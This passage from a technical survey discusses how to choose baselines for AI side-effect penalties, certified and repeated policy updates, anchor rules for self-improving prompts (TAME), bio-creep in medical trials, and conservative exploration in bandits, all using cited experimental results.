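Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car. The coffee would then stay in its cup in the baseline, so spilling it would count as a side effect. But they add that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Following the road does not apply to a kitchen robot, and even for a car it makes a planned turn or an emergency stop look like a side effect.

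Some environments don't include a no-op. Overman and Bayati tested their method on text adventure games in which the player must choose one of about five actions at each step. As the baseline, they used the action that a language model judged to involve the fewest ethical violations, such as lying or stealing. Smaller language models scored every option, and the penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and the baseline's. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps. Only violations beyond those of the baseline action count.

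| Agent | First game: violations | First game: reward | Second game: violations | Second game: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Penalised, with a target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The penalised agent stayed close to its target and kept most of the reward. The zeros in the first row follow from the definition. If every available action involves betraying someone, the least bad betrayal counts as no violation. This is reasonable for judging a choice between bad options, but a low score doesn't mean the agent did little harm.

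The baseline is also a fallback, because the agent always takes the baseline action once the weight is high enough. The proof that violations stay near the target assumes that the baseline action never causes a violation. Even standing still doesn't strictly meet this condition in the grid with the animals, because the paper's formula counts staying in a cell as harm if an animal appears there.

### Choosing a default for the task

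*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argues that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that designing one for tasks such as driving requires expert knowledge, can take a long time, and isn't always possible. Krakovna and colleagues, in their work on future tasks, instead intend their baseline to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. If the default turns out badly, the agent didn't cause the outcome, so it isn't a side effect.

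The disagreement is about when an agent is responsible for what follows from its inaction. A robot that passes a sushi bar isn't responsible for the diner's meal, but an agent that has taken over the steering is responsible if the car leaves the road. In both cases the event follows if the agent does nothing, so telling them apart requires knowing the agent's job as well as the transition probabilities. The view of Krakovna and colleagues works well for a bystander, but an agent in continuous control needs a default that includes its duties.

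*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* also argues that an agent needs some knowledge of what people value. If a factory's AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, a penalty on all change would discourage this as much as a harmful change of the same size. Similarly, a measure that treats all changes in the weather alike can't distinguish an ordinary movement that happens to alter the weather from an action that causes a hurricane.

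Random auxiliary goals are one reply, since they protected the crate and many of SafeLife's green patterns without any information about human preferences. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) shows where this can fail. Its gridworlds contain breakable vats, some with a person trapped inside. The agent uses random goals and a stepwise baseline, and is penalised only for losses. In a grid with an empty vat in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a similar grid with a person in the vat, it reduced the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. The unpenalised agent had freed the person only because the vat was on its shortest route.

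To address this, the paper adds a second term that applies the same random goals to the trapped person's position. The agent earns a bonus when its action leaves the person better able to reach those goals than a no-op would. By adding this term, the designer tells the agent whose abilities matter. With both terms, the agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time and still spared the empty vat in the other grid.

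The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is another way to build in such knowledge. An exact version caused no side effects in the three grids where they could compute it. In a harder puzzle, an unpenalised agent left three boxes stuck, while an agent using a neural-network version left about one stuck on average. They treated every reachable state as an equally likely future task, but suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback. This would make the reward depend more on what people care about, but it would not settle which default policy to use. They leave that question open, and doing nothing was harmless in all their tests.

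*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* proposes using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, to separate useful offsetting from harmful offsetting. The agent would be allowed to undo anything except what the completed task causes. It could then close the front door but not put the rescued vase back on the belt. This approach requires a correct graph and a task with a clear goal state. It could also prevent the agent from undoing harmful results of the task, such as the spread of the self-copying paint in the earlier example.

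A designer could also use a person's behaviour as the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Kosoy in which an agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy's baseline is for performance, not side effects, but a similar default could work for a car. A human driver follows the road, stops for pedestrians and turns where the journey requires it. The agent would need an accurate model of that driver, and the baseline would include the driver's mistakes.

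If nobody can specify a good default in advance, the agent could ask its designer for feedback. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* suggests treating a large penalty as a reason to ask, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. Asking suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to break a vat when nobody is inside. A moving car would still need a safe default until the answer arrived.

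## Fixed and moving baselines in repeated improvement

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, small changes can add up because each one becomes part of the next comparison. Certified updates can drift in the same way when a team tests each one against the deployed version, which already includes the earlier updates. The system can then get steadily worse even if every certificate is correct.

Repeating the process can produce better policies. Thomas and colleagues ran their single-round test in a loop called Daedalus, which collects new data with the best policy accepted so far. In 200 runs of mountain car with the t-test or the bootstrap, the loop's average return was between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. Repetition helps because better policies produce more informative data about policies that are better still.

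### Errors over many rounds

The 2015 paper states that the chance of accepting at least one policy below the required level over k rounds is at most min(1, 2δ). The 2017 erratum corrects this bound to min(1, kδ). With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, at which point it guarantees nothing.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (Boole's inequality), which gives the corrected figure. If the rounds were independent, that chance would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 40% after ten rounds. The rounds share training data, so Thomas leaves open whether this lower figure holds.

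Dividing δ among ten rounds keeps the total risk at 5%, but each test using the concentration inequality then needs roughly 60% more data for the same precision. If the loop has no planned end, δ must keep shrinking, so later updates need more and more evidence to pass.

The version of Daedalus in the experiments also kept its test data from one round to the next. This gave later tests more data, but earlier results had already influenced which policies were chosen for testing. The strict guarantee therefore covers only the rounds up to the first change of policy. Thomas and his co-authors expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the slack in the concentration inequality.

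*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used the bootstrap version of the test to train a simulated car. The planner accepts a new policy if its lower bound, at 90% confidence, exceeds the current policy's estimated return. The accepted policy then becomes the next baseline. In two simulated emergencies, the return rose steadily, while ordinary PPO training fluctuated. But at 90% confidence per test, the bound from Boole's inequality on the chance of at least one error reaches 100% after ten tests, so the steady rise is an experimental result that the test does not guarantee for the whole of training. The planner also has a fixed baseline, a rule-based driver that takes over when the learned policy would do worse.

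### Losses that each test permits

Repeated updates can cause losses even if every test result is correct. If each version may score up to 0.02 less than the one before, ten updates can lower the score by 0.20. If every version must instead score at most 0.02 below the original, the total loss cannot exceed 0.02, ignoring estimation error.

The moving baseline is harmless when only one score matters and each update must truly improve it, because every version then beats the original too. The drift comes from tolerated losses. Most systems with several requirements must tolerate some losses, because otherwise a tiny loss on one requirement would block an update that greatly improves the others.

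Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse this problem for AI systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts. Such a system handles several categories of task, and a language model proposes edits to the prompt. The rule deploys an edit if it passes two checks:

1. Its estimated average score over all categories exceeds the current version's by at least a margin τ.
2. In every category c, its estimated score is at least a_c − η, where a_c is the "anchor" for that category and η the tolerance.

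The anchor can be the current version's score, which can rise or fall; the starting version's score, which stays fixed; or the best score any deployed version has reached, which can only rise.

Their counterexample shows why the current version is a poor anchor. Suppose η = 0.02, τ = 0.005 and the scores are known exactly. The system starts with scores of 1 and 0 in two categories, and each edit lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.03. The average rises by 0.005 each time, so every edit passes both checks. After ten edits the scores are 0.80 and 0.30, and after 33 the first score has fallen by 0.66. With either of the other two anchors, the rule accepts the first edit and rejects the second.

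In a second example, the starting score differs from the best score. The first category begins at 0.50 and the second at 0.10. Six edits raise the first category to 0.80 without lowering the second. The next 25 proposals each lower the first by 0.019 and raise the second by 0.035.

| Anchor | Lowering edits accepted | Final score, first category | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
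| Starting version | 16 | 0.496 | 0.578 |
| Best so far | 1 | 0.781 | 0.458 |

The current-version anchor gives the highest average, so a user who cares only about the average should prefer it. The other anchors suit categories that are requirements in their own right, such as refusing harmful requests.

### The theorem and its data requirements

Hamm and Zhang prove that with the starting anchor, every version deployed during the run satisfies

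s_c(h_t) ≥ s_c(h_0) − η − 2ε,

where s_c is the true score in category c, h_0 the starting version, h_t the version in use at step t, and ε the largest estimation error. With the best-so-far anchor, the same bound holds relative to every earlier deployed version. The proof allows for one error in the anchor and one in the new version's score. For example, suppose the starting version's true score is 0.80 but its estimate is 0.75, and a candidate's true score is 0.68 but its estimate is 0.73. With η = 0.02 the candidate passes, and the category has lost 0.12, which is exactly η + 2ε with ε = 0.05. The number of updates doesn't appear in the bound.

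By a separate theorem, every accepted edit raises the average if τ is larger than the possible error in the estimated gain.

Both theorems hold with high probability for any method of proposing edits, but they need a lot of data. Hamm and Zhang simulated systems with six categories and 300 proposed edits per run. When they enforced the theorems' conditions, none of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average. No category fell below its bound when the anchor was the starting version or the best version so far, but a category lost as much as 0.50 when the anchor was the current version.

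With 100 test tasks per category, however, the required margin was 0.19, more than almost any single edit could gain, and the rule accepted only one edit across 18,000 runs. With 20,000 tasks per category for each decision, the starting anchor achieved 77% to 86% of the gain possible with perfect evaluation, depending on how strongly the categories conflicted. Since the rule scores both the candidate and the current version, a run of that size requires 72 million answers.

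The rule can reuse one hidden set of tasks, rather than draw fresh ones for every decision, if the editor learns from it only whether each edit passed. By the paper's formulas, keeping the estimation error to at most 0.05 over 300 decisions requires about 2,400 fresh tasks per category for each decision, or 710,000 in all. A reused set needs about 14,000, provided the user replaces it after ten accepted edits.

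### Smaller samples and real prompts

Hamm and Zhang also tested the rules with 100 tasks per category and a margin of two standard errors, far below what the theorem on the average requires. They counted a category as lost if it fell more than 0.2 below its starting score at any point in a run. The simulated results in the table are averages over three problems with strong conflict between categories. In the prompt experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, both solved the tasks and edited the prompt. The six categories included sums, products and simple geometry. Each rule had 15 runs of 50 proposals.

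| Rule | Simulation: runs that lost a category | Simulation: gain in average | Prompts: runs that lost a category | Prompts: gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any edit with a higher average | 65% | 0.29 | 7 of 15 | 0.44 |
| Margin, no anchor | 45% | 0.19 | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Margin, current version | 34% | 0.17 | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |
| Margin, starting version | 1% | 0.13 | 0 of 15 | 0.37 |
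| Margin, best so far | 0% | 0.09 | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 prompt runs lost a category, compared with none of 30 with the starting or best-so-far anchor. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered the geometry score from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired every such loss, so testing only the final prompts would have found none of them, but users of the intermediate versions would have received the bad answers.

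The prompt experiment can't show whether the starting version is a better anchor than the current one, because runs anchored to the current version accepted only about four edits each. At a tolerance of 0.05 per edit, the permitted losses add up to only about 0.2. In one of the simulated problems, the share of runs that lost a category when anchored to the current version grew from 15% after 100 proposals to 58% after all 300.

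The stricter anchors reduced improvement somewhat. Per prompt run, the best-so-far anchor blocked 5.4 edits that had passed the check on the average, while the starting anchor blocked 1.9. But with the starting anchor, at least one category fell more than 0.2 below its best level in four of 15 runs, which never happened with the best-so-far anchor.

None of these prompt runs had a useful certificate. With 100 tasks per category, the theorem permits a loss of about 0.5, which is more than geometry's starting score of 0.29. The anchors also protect only measured categories. Hamm and Zhang note that an edit can remove one of several overlapping safeguards without changing any score, and no version of the rule would reject such an edit.

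### Bio-creep in medicine

Medical researchers identified this kind of drift in non-inferiority trials long before anyone applied such rules to prompts. These trials test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can pass and become the comparison for the next trial. If each trial shows only that the new treatment keeps at least half the effect of the last one, three trials guarantee only an eighth of the original effect.

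*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about coronary stents and heart valves whose manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. Flaws in a trial make the problem worse. For example, if patients switch between treatments, the two groups become more alike, so an inferior treatment looks closer to the standard. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

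The remedies resemble a fixed baseline. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain by comparing all the candidate treatment lengths in one trial.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in diagnostic software. They expect the risk to be higher than with drugs because a manufacturer can change software quickly and easily. In their simulations, an update had to be no more than 0.05 worse in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and better in at least one.

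In one scenario, each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

| Approval policy | Declining proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
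| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The moving baseline failed in the first scenario, and the fixed baseline failed in the second because software that had improved well beyond the original could lose most of that progress and still pass the comparison. Comparing with every approved version worked in both scenarios, much as the best-so-far anchor does.

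This last policy also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2. The allowance becomes available again as old tests leave the window, so δ doesn't have to shrink forever, but the policy doesn't limit total errors over the software's life. It also approves good updates more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753, compared with 0.771 for the policy that compared updates only with the last version.

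### Spending a surplus on exploration

The rules so far judge each version separately. A different kind of guarantee applies to the total reward over time, so a system can use past gains to offset losses from experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below its usual level at any time.

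A bandit problem consists of repeated choices among options with unknown average rewards. If μ₀ is the default option's average reward and α is the fraction of that reward the user is willing to lose, the expected rewards of the chosen options must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t after every round t. The amount above this minimum is the budget, and each use of the default adds αμ₀ to it.

If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the required total grows by 0.45 per round. An untested option might give no reward, so the algorithm has to build up a surplus of 0.45 before trying it once.

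| Rounds | Choice | Reward counted so far | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Default | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | New option, counted as 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 11–19 | Default | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | New option, counted as 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

At first, the system can therefore explore in one round out of ten, or one in 100 with α = 0.01. If the new option is good, exploration soon speeds up, because the algorithm credits every past trial with a lower confidence bound on the option's average reward. If that bound is 0.1 after 100 trials, the algorithm credits those trials with a total reward of 10, instead of the zero it credited at first. Once the bound exceeds 0.45, further trials add to the budget.

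Wu and his co-authors call this method Conservative UCB. They compare it with a simpler method that uses the default until the budget can cover all the losses of ordinary learning. In the example, the simpler method multiplies the worst-case loss from learning by about 20, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed term to it. They prove that no algorithm can avoid such an added loss in the worst case. If the default's average reward is unknown, Conservative UCB can estimate it along the way.

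*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that a related algorithm, CLUCB, often uses the baseline for a very long time before it explores. The paper suggests checking the condition only at set intervals and choosing options that both add to the budget and provide information. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, returning to the baseline policy may not increase the budget immediately. For example, a delivery robot that has wandered off its route must first find its way back.

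A cumulative guarantee suits revenue better than patient safety, because a surplus from one patient does not compensate another. It can also become very loose. If the system in the example earns 0.7 per round for 1,000 rounds, it builds up a budget of 250 and could then earn nothing for 555 rounds without breaking the constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, under which the expected reward in every round must reach the required fraction of the baseline's. The system then can't use past surpluses to justify a risky trial, so it can choose only options it already has reason to believe are good enough.

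### When a fixed baseline ages

A fixed baseline prevents drift only while it remains a meaningful standard. Suppose a website's old policy had a click rate of 4% when the company tested it, but the visitors have since changed and it would now get 6%. A new policy that gets 5% passes a test against the recorded 4%, although it is worse than the old one. If the old policy would now get only 3%, a new policy that gets 3.5% fails the test, although it is better.

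Thomas and his co-authors warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. They add that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. However, retraining does not update a recorded threshold. The starting anchor in *TAME* is also a recorded score, so it has the same weakness. Medicine has a similar problem called placebo creep. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* explains that a drug's advantage over placebo may be smaller today than in the original trial, so a margin based on that trial can be too large.

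The simulations by Feng and colleagues include such changes. In one, the unchanged original software averaged a sensitivity of 0.712 over the run but ended at 0.652. The approval policy still worked there, because the changes didn't affect which version was better. In another simulation, the ranking of versions kept reversing, and updates that looked good when tested became harmful soon afterwards. Average sensitivity was 0.687 with the approval policy and 0.712 with no updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before relying on automatic approval.

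Recertification therefore requires new measurements of both the baseline and the candidate. The simplest method is to run both on the same recent cases, which is possible only if the developer has kept the old version working. Diagnostic software is easy to test this way because it can read a stored scan without affecting anyone. For a treatment policy, somebody would have to use the old policy on patients again or estimate its results from recent logs, which become less useful as current practice diverges from the old policy.

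Reviewers also have to decide whether to replace the baseline. Feng et al. suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. If each review adopts the current version as the new baseline, the baseline still moves, only more slowly. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a review every two years, the permitted loss over ten years is 0.25. To prevent this, reviewers can require a new baseline to be better than the old one on current data, and keep earlier baselines in the comparison. They also need a minimum standard that doesn't depend on any earlier version, in case changing conditions have made all of them unsafe.
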